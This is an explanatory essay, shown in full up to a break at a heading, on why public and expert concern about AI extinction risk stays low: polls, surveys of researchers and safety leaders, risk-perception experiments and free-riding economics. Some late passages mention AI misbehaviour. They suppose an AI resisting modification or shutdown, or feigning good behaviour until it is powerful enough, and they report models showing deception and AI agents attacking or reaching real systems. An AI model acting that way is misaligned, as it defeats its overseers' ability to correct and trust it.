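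Extinction also ranks near the bottom of people's concerns about AI. In April 2026, 63% of the people YouGov asked were very concerned about misleading deepfakes, 54% about privacy and 45% about jobs. Of the 15 harms listed, the reinforcement of society's biases worried people least, but 37% were still very concerned about it, twice the figure for the end of the human race. People may worry more about bias because they think it far more likely than extinction or have already experienced it, not necessarily because they think it is worse.

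Politicians could easily misread polls that let people call every issue important. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) covers an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre. About eight in ten American adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same of protecting workers, and majorities said it of the environment and economic growth. Respondents didn't have to choose between these goals. When The Argument made voters choose just two issues, very few chose AI.

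In The Argument's figures, a quarter of all voters thought extinction from AI likely but left AI out of their top two issues, while only about 2% thought it likely and put AI in their top two. So roughly one in 14 of the voters who thought extinction likely ranked AI that high, compared with about one in 18 of everyone else. The percentages are rounded, so the exact ratios are uncertain, but believing that AI will probably end humanity seems to have made very little difference to whether a voter treated AI as a priority.

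Lakshya Jain, who directs The Argument's political data, thinks voters will see the danger as theoretical until they see AI affecting their own lives, and that opinion could then shift quickly. He compares it to abortion, where polls did not show how badly the end of Roe v. Wade would hurt Republicans until it happened. The survey predates the attack on Hugging Face, so the figure for AI may already be higher than 6%.

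People can also have sensible reasons to rank AI low. An issue doesn't help a voter choose between candidates if she sees no difference between them on it, and few Americans in the October poll thought either party had an advantage on AI. Others feel powerless. Ron Theusch, a truck driver from Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main fear was losing work to self-driving trucks. He also brought up *The Terminator*, and said about where AI was heading, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it".

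*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people. The paper suggests that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't easily picture themselves in a story about extinction. A simpler explanation is that people have seen jobs disappear before and have some idea of what a government could do about it.

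### The Zurich experiments

Critics of extinction warnings often say these warnings distract the public from harm AI is already doing. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this claim in three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. One group read headlines warning that AI could cause a catastrophe, another about harm it already does, such as spreading misinformation, and a third about how it might help people. The experiments then measured how worried participants were about future catastrophes and about present problems.

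According to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, reading headlines about AI catastrophe made people more afraid of one. But they remained alert to present harms, and still worried much more about biased decisions and job losses than about the end of humanity.

People can evidently become more worried about one danger without worrying less about another. But a regulator who spends a week on runaway AI can't spend that week on biased hiring software, and money is limited in the same way. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the Zurich result counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and the agendas of institutions. It cites work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI have made documented social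 and environmental harms less visible.

The experiments also suggest that better publicity alone would not make extinction a leading concern. The headlines raised people's fear of catastrophe, but present problems still worried them more. But a few headlines are a weak treatment compared with months of news coverage or a serious accident.

### What AI researchers and safety leaders put first

Most AI researchers, like the public, put something other than extinction first among their worries about AI. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a University College London survey of over 4,000 researchers in more than 90 countries. It included the open question "What worries you most about AI?", and the team sorted 3,718 answers into topics by hand.

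| Topic | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Public misunderstanding of AI | 5.4% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |

Existential risk came sixteenth, and about the same share of university and industry researchers were worried about it. More researchers were worried about hype.

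The ranking depends partly on how the team defined its categories. A fear that AI will escape human control could be counted under existential risk, alignment and control, advanced AI (2.0%) or disempowerment (1.0%). Together these four categories make up at most 10.4% of the answers, about as much as malicious use, though not everyone who mentioned alignment was thinking of extinction. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, acknowledges that it involved subjective judgement.

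An open-ended question also records only what comes to mind first. The London survey is good evidence that few researchers are preoccupied with extinction, but it can't show how many would call the risk negligible.

The 59 safety leaders surveyed in February 2026 are preoccupied with existential risk from AI, but they are a self-selected group. The audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard may have been even more strongly self-selected. Before the event, the audience's average estimate of the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment was 50.5%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Neither group's answers can be taken to represent those of AI researchers in general, let alone the public.

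The safety leaders' priorities for money and effort are harder to predict than their fears. They rated whether people working on existential risk should put less or more effort into each danger, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). Preventing people from using AI to seize lasting power, for example by setting up a permanent dictatorship, averaged +0.78, and 43 of the 59 leaders wanted more of this work. Takeover by AI systems with goals of their own, the danger most people associate with the field, averaged −0.14.

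The leaders may still fear such a takeover. The survey was about the next dollar or hour of work, and extra effort may be less needed on a danger that already gets much of the field's attention than on a neglected one. Those who expected AI to be able to do nearly all jobs by 2032 leaned towards more work on AI takeover, while those who expected it later leaned clearly towards less. One critic pointed out that widely read memos for the conference had promoted human takeover as a concern. The organisers replied that many people probably answered before reading them.

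When asked which fields most needed significantly more resources, the leaders favoured advocacy and policy. Only 15% chose technical safety research, which came tenth out of 14. In their memos for the conference, they broadly agreed that the field lacked talented people more than money.

Misuse by people is prominent in all of these surveys. It tops the London researchers' list, and the safety leaders want more work on an extreme version of it. When Quinnipiac asked Americans to choose, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing so by themselves. A government might therefore win more public support for reducing catastrophic risk if it started with AI-assisted weapons rather than runaway AI.

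### Paying with slower progress

Many Americans say they would accept slower AI development in return for safety. In a Quinnipiac poll, 86% favoured making companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed AI down, and 9% were against it. Given four options for the pace of development, 30% wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), which reports a September poll of 2,051 adults, also found that Americans wanted to slow AI rather than stop it.

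Support looks weaker when a poll offers only a choice between pausing AI development and continuing it. In the Politico poll, 48% wanted a pause, 31% wanted development to continue and 22% didn't know. Neither option suits people who would prefer slower development. The pollster's interests can also affect the results. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that three-quarters of 2,000 adults wanted strong regulation, but the institute campaigns for such regulation.

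These answers are still stated preferences, and the reported questions didn't say how much a slowdown would cost. If AI greatly speeds up growth, a year's delay could leave later incomes about 7% lower. Many people who support a slowdown might accept that loss, especially if they don't expect to share in the growth, but many probably imagined that technology companies would pay.

### Paying with money

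No known major poll has asked how much tax people would pay to make extinction by AI less likely. The large sums in economists' papers come from models. Jones used the value of a statistical life to derive his figure of $100,000 for avoiding a 1% risk of death. Growiec and Prettner calculate that a benevolent planner would give up at least 70% of consumption every year to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. Households asked whether they would give up that much might answer differently.

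Surveys alone can't establish how much people would pay to reduce the risk from AI, because people tend to say they would pay more than they actually do. Economists call this hypothetical bias. In 2001, John List and Craig Gallet reviewed 29 experiments and found that people overstated what they would pay by a factor of about three on average. In 2005, James Murphy and colleagues compared hypothetical with real payments in 28 studies and found a median ratio of 1.35, with much larger overstatements in a few cases. Most of these studies involved things more familiar than human extinction, so neither figure is a reliable correction for survey answers about AI.

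Several causes probably contribute:

- A respondent who spends nothing doesn't have to work out what she would go without.
- A large figure is a cheap way to show that she cares, or to please the interviewer.
- If she thinks the survey might lead to a safety programme that other people will fund, she gains by exaggerating.
- When she is unsure, saying yes costs her no more than saying no.

A referendum design removes some of these problems. Researchers describe a specific programme and a tax that everyone must pay if it passes, then ask people to vote yes or no. They randomly assign different tax amounts to different groups and measure how support falls as the tax rises. The median willingness to pay is the amount at which half would vote yes.

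Shulman and Thornley's package would suit such a test. It would cost about $120 per American a year for ten years and, on their cautious assumption, lower each person's chance of dying in a catastrophe by about 5.5 in 10,000 over the decade. At the usual value of $10 million a life, that reduction is worth about $550 a year per person. If most people voted against the package at $120, either they doubt that it would work or they care less about this risk than the usual value of a life implies. Telling a second group to assume that it works could help separate the two explanations.

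Compulsory payment changes what a no vote means. Someone who refuses to donate $120 may only think that the amount is too small to help, or that others should pay first. Neither reason applies to a tax on everyone. If respondents also believe the result could influence the government, they have good reason to answer honestly, because a false answer could leave them paying more than the programme is worth to them or losing a programme they want. But few people taking an ordinary online survey are likely to believe that the result will influence Congress.

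Researchers could run a donation experiment in which they give each participant a real $20 to keep or share with a charity that works on AI safety, and ask another group what they would do with an imaginary $20. The difference between the groups would directly measure hypothetical bias. Real gifts would still be a poor measure of what safety is worth to people, because safety is a public good and a selfish participant does best by keeping the money. Some people would also give for the pleasure of giving, whatever the cause.

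Such an experiment would be more useful for comparing people. If those who say extinction is likely gave no more than those who don't, that would suggest their answers to pollsters have little bearing on what they do. The near-identical priorities in The Argument's poll make this a real possibility. Adding a malaria charity as a third option would also show how participants rank AI against other causes when they are spending real money.

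## How people judge small chances of very large losses

Voters who think AI will probably end humanity are hardly more likely than other voters to treat it as a priority. Psychologists have studied how people respond to unlikely losses for half a century, and their experiments suggest several reasons why a belief about extinction might have so little effect. But they have also found people paying far too much to avoid remote dangers. How people respond seems to depend largely on whether they read about a danger or learn about it from experience.

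### When people are told the odds

In an expected-value calculation, a 1% chance of a loss counts for exactly a hundredth of a certain one. Prospect theory, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman developed to describe how people actually choose, replaces each probability with a decision weight, meaning the influence it has on the choice. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, estimated this weight for a loss with probability *p*:

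*w(p) = p^0.69 / (p^0.69 + (1 − p)^0.69)^(1/0.69)*

The weight people give to a probability *p* of a loss can be calculated as *p*^0.69 / (*p*^0.69 + (1 − *p*)^0.69)^(1/0.69). If *p* is 1%, this is 0.0417 / (0.0417 + 0.9931)^(1/0.69), or about 0.040, so people treat a 1% chance of a loss as if it were about 4%.

The table gives the weights for larger risks. The last column shows how much each weight falls when the probability falls by 0.1 percentage points, which matters because a safety programme might reduce the risk only slightly.

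| Probability of the loss | Weight in the decision | Weight removed by a cut of 0.1 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.0% | 0.27 points |
| 10% | 17% | 0.10 points |
| 50% | 45% | 0.06 points |
| 90% | 77% | 0.13 points |

People who follow the formula give too much weight to a 1% risk. But someone who thinks AI has a 50% chance of killing everyone would value a small cut in that risk only about a quarter as much as someone who puts the risk at 1%. Overweighting can therefore make people eager to eliminate a small danger but fairly indifferent to slightly reducing a large one.

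The formula is based on choices that 25 graduate students made between gambles and certain sums of money. The median certain loss they would accept to avoid a 1% chance of losing $400 was $14, or 3.5 times the expected loss. For a 1% chance of losing $200, it was only $3, or 1.5 times the expected loss. The 4% is a rough figure even for money, because Tversky and Kahneman claim a good fit only for probabilities between 5% and 95%, and warn that people may greatly overweight very small probabilities or ignore them altogether.

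Their theory also includes a tendency that works against overweighting. They estimate that a loss ten times as large feels only about 7.6 times as bad. If the same were true of deaths, a disaster that killed 8 billion people would feel about 440 times as bad as one that killed 8 million, instead of a thousand times.

### When people learn the odds from experience

People judge many everyday risks, such as crossing a road, without being told the odds. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues tested whether people treat rare events differently when they have to discover the odds themselves. Half of the 100 students, from the Technion in Israel, read a description of each gamble. The others saw two unlabelled buttons and could press them as often as they liked to see sample outcomes before choosing one to play for real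 money.

In the problem most like a rare disaster, students chose between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32, which was slightly worse on average. Of the students who read the odds, 64% took the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who learned by pressing buttons. The students who learned from experience acted as if the rare loss mattered less than it did.

One reason is that the students stopped sampling early. The median student drew about 15 samples in total, or roughly seven from each button. With seven draws, there is a 48% chance of never seeing an event that has a 10% probability, and a 93% chance of never seeing one that has a 1% probability. All 12 students who saw the large loss less often than its odds implied chose the gamble, but only 6 of the other 13 did. Students also gave more weight to recent draws, which usually don't include a rare event.

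Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, discuss Craig Fox and Liat Hadar's objection that sampling error explains the result, because the students weighed what they saw sensibly but had seen too little. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, combined 80 sets of data and found that small samples were the largest cause of the gap, though some gap remained when researchers nearly eliminated sampling error. By one measure, choices from description and experience differed by 9.7 percentage points on average. The difference was about 20 points when one option was safe and almost nothing when both were risky.

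Each year in which AI kills nobody on a large scale is reassuring, much as a harmless outcome is when people sample a gamble by pressing a button. But a few such years are very weak evidence that the risk is low. If AI had carried a 1% yearly risk of extinction for the past five years, there would still have been about a 95% chance that we survived. The record also can't include an extinction, however large the risk was, because nobody would be left to look back on it.

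People also hear estimates of AI risk from experts. Other experiments have told people the odds, then let them choose repeatedly and see the results. People who knew they had a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20 at first preferred a certain loss of 1, but came to prefer the gamble after fewer than five rounds. Something similar might happen to a person who tells a pollster that AI has a 10% chance of ending humanity. She may think of the warnings when the pollster asks, but make her plans based on years in which the warnings did not come true.

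Nobody has tested this explanation directly for AI, and there is reason to doubt part of it. In the meta-analysis, the gap nearly vanishes when both options are risky, and someone who thinks, like Amodei, that a general pause would also be dangerous sees no safe option.

### Insurance against floods

In the 1970s the economist Howard Kunreuther and his colleagues surveyed about 3,000 American homeowners in places exposed to floods or earthquakes. Many had no insurance, although the government heavily subsidised flood cover. Many of the uninsured knew little about what they could buy or what it cost. Kunreuther concluded that people often treat a probability below some personal threshold as zero, without weighing it against the size of the loss.

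In experiments by Paul Slovic and colleagues in 1977, people were more willing to insure against likely small losses than against unlikely large ones, even when the expected loss was the same. A household that wanted to avoid ruin should be more willing to insure against the large losses.

In 1993 Gary McClelland and colleagues had people bid for insurance in a laboratory. When a loss was unlikely, some bid nothing and others bid much more than the expected loss. An average would hide this split. If half of a group ignored a 1% risk and the other half treated it as 8%, the average would suggest that people treated it as 4%.

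The way a probability is stated can move it across the threshold at which people take a risk seriously. A house with a 1% chance of flooding each year has a 22% chance of flooding at least once in 25 years, and Kunreuther and Robert Meyer recommend telling owners the second figure. AI risk can also be stated per year or over a longer period. Stated per year, Hinton's estimate is about 1%, the same as the chance of flooding that defines a high-risk zone on official US maps. Flooding is a familiar danger, yet Choi, Diffenbaugh and Burke cite estimates that more than two-thirds of exposed American properties are uninsured.

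In *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, Gallagher (2014) found that the number of flood insurance policies rose by about 9% in the year after a flood, then steadily returned to its old level over roughly nine years. The number rose by a third as much in communities that were not flooded but shared a television market with those that were. In a summary for the London School of Economics, Gallagher (2014) notes that homeowners discount floods from many years ago even though detailed maps describe the risk. His data are consistent with people learning sensibly from the floods they know about, but forgetting older ones or never having heard of them.

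Kunreuther and Erwann Michel-Kerjan also found that people who bought flood insurance typically kept it for only two to four years, less time than most households stay in a home. Some probably thought the premiums were wasted because no flood had come.

People also go without flood insurance for reasons other than misjudging the risk. Some owners cannot afford it, and *Flood risk and the U.S. housing market* points out that households may wrongly expect the government to pay for the damage. This last reason does not apply to extinction, because nobody could be compensated afterwards. But flood insurance protects the person who buys it. If many people neglect a danger even when they can buy protection for themselves, they would probably do little about one that they could reduce only by acting together.

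If people respond to AI as they do to floods, concern will rise after incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face, mostly where the news covers them heavily. Without another incident, it would then fade over the next few years, even if experts' estimates stayed the same.

### Insensitivity to scale

A much-cited experiment suggests that people hardly notice how large a disaster is. In 1992 William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups what they would pay for nets to keep migrating birds from drowning in waste-oil ponds. They told one group that the nets would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000 and another 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88, so people offered 10% more to save a hundred times as many birds. Kahneman's suggested explanation was that people picture a single exhausted bird, its feathers soaked in oil, and offer an amount that reflects how the picture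 makes them feel.

Michael Hanemann, an economist who defended such surveys, pointed out that the questionnaire also described the birds as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the population. These sound similar, so people who paid attention to them had little reason to give very different answers. The researchers had also recruited people in shopping malls, where few would think hard about the questions. Exxon sponsored the research while facing claims over the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, which gave it an interest in discrediting surveys of this kind. In a 1997 review, Richard Carson listed about 30 surveys in which people did offer more for a larger benefit.

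People seem rarely to ignore the size of a benefit completely, but the amount they offer to pay commonly rises by much less than the benefit does. That is partly reasonable, since someone who would give $80 to save 2,000 birds may not have $8,000 to save 200,000. A limited budget doesn't affect people's answers when they only have to judge which of two disasters is worse, so such judgements are a better test of how people think about extinction.

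### Whether people find extinction uniquely bad

The philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. He expected most people to think the difference between peace and the first war was greater, but he thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because only the second would end humanity's future.

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked members of the public to rank three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people and one that kills 100%. Participants who ranked them in that order then said which difference in badness was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% or the one between 80% and 100%. Those who chose the second difference found extinction "uniquely bad".

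The researchers randomly assigned 1,251 British participants to one of five versions of the question. In one version the victims were zebras, and in another the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. A third reminded participants that humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe and go on to a long future. In a fourth, survivors would eventually enjoy a very long future without war, crime or sadness. The researchers repeated the experiment with 855 Americans, and used two of the versions with 196 Oxford students and 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. The table shows how many of the participants who gave the expected ranking found extinction uniquely bad.

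| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People focused on existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Reminder of the long-term future | 50% | 39% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the victims and neglect the long-term consequences. The reminder roughly doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad, though it contained nothing they couldn't have worked out themselves. The results for zebras and sterility support the idea that sympathy for the victims distracts people from the future, although the effect of sterility was not statistically significant in the American sample. People who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were also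 more likely to find extinction uniquely bad.

However, the majority may still value humanity's future. Suppose someone counts every death equally and values the future lost through extinction at *F* times the lives of everyone now alive. If the deaths of everyone now alive count as a loss of 1, the smaller catastrophe is a loss of 0.8, and going from there to extinction adds a loss of 0.2 + *F*. She finds extinction uniquely bad only if this second loss is larger than the first, which requires *F* to be more than 0.6. With today's population, she could value the future at up to about 5 billion lives and still agree with the majority.

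The study also explains less about spending than it seems to. A government that ignored future people would still have reason to protect everyone now alive, and Shulman and Thornley's case for spending rests mostly on protecting people alive today. Failing to see extinction as uniquely bad might explain why the public doesn't treat it differently from other catastrophes, but not why it would neglect a 10% chance of everyone dying.

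Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, studied how such judgements relate to priorities. In two American samples and a Chinese one, between 66% and 70% of participants found extinction bad, compared with 78% of Americans in the earlier work. The researchers did not ask again whether it is uniquely bad. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5% and the median Chinese participant at 15%.

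These answers suggest that respondents did not consider extinction practically impossible. The median American also thought the world should spend 11% of its income on preventing extinction, more than the average in Jones's simulations, and 63% of Americans agreed that prevention should be society's highest priority. But when another American sample ranked prevention against seven other issues, it came sixth on average, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The median American in the first sample said the chance of extinction would have to be 30% for prevention to deserve the top place.

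Two experiments tried to change these priorities:

- Half of 1,000 Americans first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million people, and said how likely it would have to be to become the top priority. This lowered the probability they then required for human extinction from a median of 20% to 9.5%, but they gave extinction no higher priority against other issues than the rest did.
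- Some of another 568 Americans spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the probability of a disaster by its size. Their priorities did not differ from those of the untrained group either, and they thought extinction less likely, with a median of 5% instead of 12%.

The city question evidently made people notice the scale of extinction, so insensitivity to scale does not fully explain why extinction ranked low. Coleman and colleagues suggest that priorities may be relatively fixed and depend little on stated probabilities. Participants may also have cared more about people suffering now, or doubted that money would achieve much. In one sample, 92% said humanity could reduce the risk at least slightly, but a slight reduction may not seem worth a worse health service.

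Another possible explanation is that the yearly risk falls below Kunreuther's threshold. A 5% risk spread over a century is about 1 in 2,000 a year, a twentieth of the annual chance of flooding that defines an American flood zone.

The data come from 2022 to 2024, before the incidents of 2026, and the questions mention AI only as one example among others. Nobody appears to have repeated Parfit's comparison using AI as the cause of extinction.

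### Vivid dangers and unfamiliar ones

People often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, a habit that Tversky and Kahneman called the availability heuristic. In a 1978 study by Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues, Americans thought tornadoes killed more people than asthma, though asthma killed about 20 times as many. Unlike tornadoes, most asthma deaths don't make the news.

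In *Probability Neglect* (2002), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that strong feelings can make people ignore probability almost entirely. He drew on an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, who asked students what they would pay to avoid a painful but harmless electric shock. The median was $7 for a 1% chance of the shock and $10 for a 99% chance. When the threat was losing $20 instead, the medians for the same chances were $1 and $18. Sunstein worried mostly about excessive alarm, such as when voters frightened by a terrorist attack demand expensive protection from something very unlikely to hurt them.

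Jonathan Wiener, another legal scholar, argued in *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* (2016) that societies neglect the rarest and largest dangers. He reasoned that people have no experience that brings such dangers to mind, and that they grow numb when the number of victims is very large. He added that the threat of punishment does not deter people from mistakes that would also destroy the courts.

Slovic and colleagues found an example of such numbing in 1997. People thought saving 4,500 lives in a refugee camp was more worthwhile if the camp held 11,000 people than if it held 250,000. Wiener's point about experience is harder to reconcile with the surveys by Coleman and colleagues, in which people readily gave extinction a 5% chance. Lack of experience may make a danger seem less pressing without making people call it unlikely. Films may also supply examples that history doesn't, as with the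 truck driver who told the Associated Press about *The Terminator*.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applied research on cognitive biases to global risks in a 2008 essay, *Cognitive Biases Potentially Affecting Judgment of Global Risks*. He used research on flood insurance to argue that people would underestimate unprecedented disasters, and research on drowning birds to argue that they would fail to grasp the size of such disasters. He added that thinking about extinction seems to change how people reason, so that someone who would never hurt a child wonders aloud whether humanity deserves to survive.

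The essay also describes an error that makes people too alarmed. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the next year. They asked another group about the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in relations. The second group gave a higher probability, although a break that follows an invasion can't be more likely than a break for any reason. A detailed story of AI taking over the world may seem too likely in the same way, because each added detail makes the story easier to imagine but less likely to be exactly right. Someone who imagines only one such story may still underestimate the total risk, since AI could cause a disaster in many other ways.

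### Biases can explain both alarm and neglect

With so many biases to choose from, almost any level of concern can be made to look like a mistake. The American Economic Association (2016), in a summary of Gallagher's study, notes that people sometimes blow small likelihoods out of proportion and sometimes neglect them entirely. Most of the findings can be used in either direction:

| Finding | Likely to raise concern when | Likely to lower concern when |
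|---|---|---|
| Probability weighting | People read that a disaster has a small probability | The risk is large and a measure would reduce it slightly |
| Learning from experience | A disaster has just happened | Years pass without one |
| Threshold | Someone states the risk over a long period | Someone states it per year |
| Availability | News and films provide vivid examples | Nothing similar comes to mind |
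| Probability neglect | The outcome frightens people | The outcome leaves them cold |
| Insensitivity to scale | The disaster is fairly small | The disaster is enormous |

Readers who think the public is too calm about AI can pick explanations from the right-hand column, while those who think the warnings are hysterical can pick from the middle one. Yudkowsky warned in his essay that people who know about biases can use that knowledge to dismiss whatever they dislike, and he advised settling the facts about a risk before diagnosing anyone's psychology.

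An explanation becomes more convincing when it predicts something that the others don't. Several experiments could test the main candidates for AI:

- *Experience.* Pollsters could ask the same people the same question every few months. If concern jumps after an incident and fades like flood insurance while experts' estimates stay constant, people are probably reacting to recent events.
- *Threshold.* Researchers could tell one group that the risk is 1% a year and another that it is about 10% a decade, then ask both to vote on a tax to reduce it. A threshold would show up as many people refusing to pay anything in the first group and far fewer in the second.
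- *Scale.* Separate groups could value the same cut in the probability of an AI disaster that kills 8 million, 800 million or 8 billion people. Nearly equal answers would point to insensitivity, provided that the tax was low enough for most people to afford.
- *Probability neglect.* Researchers could describe the disaster vividly to some people and drily to others, and vary its probability from 0.1% to 10%. If Sunstein is right, the probability should matter less to those who read the vivid version.

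These tests could show that people are inconsistent, because their answers should not depend on whether a risk is stated per year or per decade. They could not show whether people worry too much or too little overall, because that requires a good independent estimate of the risk. Such estimates exist for floods and for electric shocks in a laboratory, but not for AI. Someone who treats a stated 1% risk as 4% is too worried if the true risk is 1%, but not worried enough if Hinton's 10% is right.

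## Whether present behaviour is rational

A person could judge the danger from AI without bias and still do nothing about it, because almost all the benefit of her efforts would go to other people. Economists call it free-riding when someone enjoys a public good but leaves others to provide it.

### Free-riding by citizens

Suppose that $100 billion would cut a 1% risk of extinction to zero, and that every dollar buys the same reduction. A gift of $1,000 then lowers the risk by one in ten billion. If the giver values her life at $10 million, that reduction is worth a tenth of a cent to her. At the same value per life, it is worth $340,000 to 340 million Americans. The whole programme would be worth $34 trillion to them, or 340 times what it costs.

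A selfish American therefore does best by keeping her money, whatever the others do. If everyone reasons this way, nobody pays. Inaction can then be rational for each person but not for the group, because they all live with a risk that each would gladly have spent $294 to remove.

Voting has the same problem. Andrew Gelman and colleagues estimated that the average American voter had about a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election. If only one candidate would enact the programme, a vote for that candidate would be worth about $570,000 to the country but about a sixth of a cent to the voter.

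This reasoning justifies not giving only for people who are very selfish. The $1,000 gift is worth making for anyone who values a stranger's safety at 0.3% of her own, or at 0.012% if she counts foreigners too. Most people probably care about others at least that much, so they would need a different reason not to give, such as a better use for the money. In the example, $1,000 spent on the AI programme saves 0.83 lives worldwide in expectation, compared with 0.2 if it buys malaria nets at $5,000 per life saved. But if the AI programme were a hundred times less effective, the nets would save about 24 times as many lives as the programme.

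### Countries and companies that wait for others

A government can tax everyone who benefits, so it has less reason to free-ride than a citizen does. If a life is valued at $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, and any country with more than a million people would gain by paying the whole $100 billion itself. For Denmark, with six million people, the benefit would be about $600 billion. A government that believed these figures might still hope that another would pay, but it should not let the programme fail if it could afford to fund it.

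Free-riding between countries is a bigger obstacle when prevention is expensive. Shulman and Thornley imagine a measure that costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points over a decade. On their cautious assumptions, the measure is worth $646 billion to the United States, so the country would not pay for it alone. But a group of countries could share the cost and all gain.

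Free-riding explains the inaction of citizens better than it explains the inaction of large governments. Within a government, though, free-riding returns, because the politicians who push for prevention suffer much of the political damage and get only a small part of the benefit. The economist Joshua Gans mentions a calculation by Judy Chevalier that spending on asteroid defence implies a value of about $750,000 a life, less than a tenth of the usual figure. Governments seem to spend too little on protection against rare disasters even when they accept the science.

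AI companies often say that if they stopped, a rival would build the same thing anyway. If the rival were just as fast and no safer, a company that stopped would lose profits and influence without making anyone safer. If the rival were more careless, stopping would increase the danger.

But a company that withdrew would probably slow the field slightly and put less pressure on its rivals. If its withdrawal lowered the risk of extinction by half a percentage point, that would be worth $17 trillion to Americans but only $265 million to Anthropic's 5,300 employees, which is less than 1% of the company's yearly revenue. A company that considered only its own interests would therefore carry on, even if it knew it was adding to the danger. A company that says a rival would build it anyway may sincerely expect that, or may be using the claim to excuse free-riding.

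The forecast that rivals will go ahead anyway can also come true because every company acts on it. Shulman and Thornley add that the companies most likely to go ahead are those that most underestimate the danger, so a rival's confidence is poor evidence of safety. A company that continues only because of its rivals should welcome a law that binds every company, so one that says it can't stop alone but opposes every such law probably has another reason for continuing.

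Countries may have less reason to race than companies do. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, points out that countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations, because an accident at a power station mostly harms the country that allowed it. The comparison fits a faulty medical AI better than one that could kill everyone. Extinction would also destroy the careless country, so its government has a strong reason for caution. But a government that counts only its own citizens' lives will still take too much risk, because it ignores the deaths it could cause abroad.

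Gans's simpler explanation is that AI is too valuable for anyone to slow it down. If he is right, even a company without rivals would keep developing it. Offering governments an enforceable agreement to slow down together could test whether rivalry or AI's value better explains their behaviour. Governments that keep going only because of their rivals should be willing to sign, while those that mainly want AI's benefits should refuse.

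### Doubts that AI could cause extinction

Doing nothing is rational for people who think the risk is close to zero, even if they can't free-ride on others' efforts. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues note that one species wipes out another by competing for resources, hunting, or changing the environment. They argue that AI can't do any of these by itself, because it depends on people to mine metals, make chips and run power stations. In their view, AI could do without people only in a fully automated economy, and each step towards one would give people a chance to notice the danger and intervene.

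This is a good reason to think extinction is less likely next year than after decades of automation. But people may not recognise the warning signs, because companies would automate mines and power stations for profit and each step might seem like ordinary progress. An AI could also help someone make a deadly pathogen long before AI could survive without humans.

Gans doubts that a superintelligent AI would have a motive to kill people. He argues that it might do so if it thought they threatened its existence, but that people have no reason to threaten something so valuable. However, companies retrain and replace even their most valuable models. Shulman and Thornley note that a powerful AI could learn that letting people modify it or switch it off is a poor way to achieve its goals.

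Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* relies on how organisations adopt new tools. If a robot was told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and stole them from a shop, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. An AI would have to pass many such tests before anyone trusted it with important decisions. But an AI with goals of its own would have reason to behave well until it was powerful enough to stop pretending. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception, but they regard it as an engineering problem that AI itself will help to solve. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both this and their view that advanced AI will spread slowly.

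Some of the evidence has changed since these sceptics wrote. El Louadi objected in *Humanity in the Age of AI* (November 2025) that nobody had observed the phenomena on which predictions of doom depend. Since then, OpenAI's agents have attacked a real company, and Anthropic's models have reached real computer systems during a security test. Both happened before anyone had decided to trust the systems with important work, which weakens the claim that testing will keep dangerous systems contained. These events still fall far short of showing that an AI can improve itself without limit or defeat humanity.

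### Doubts about the estimates

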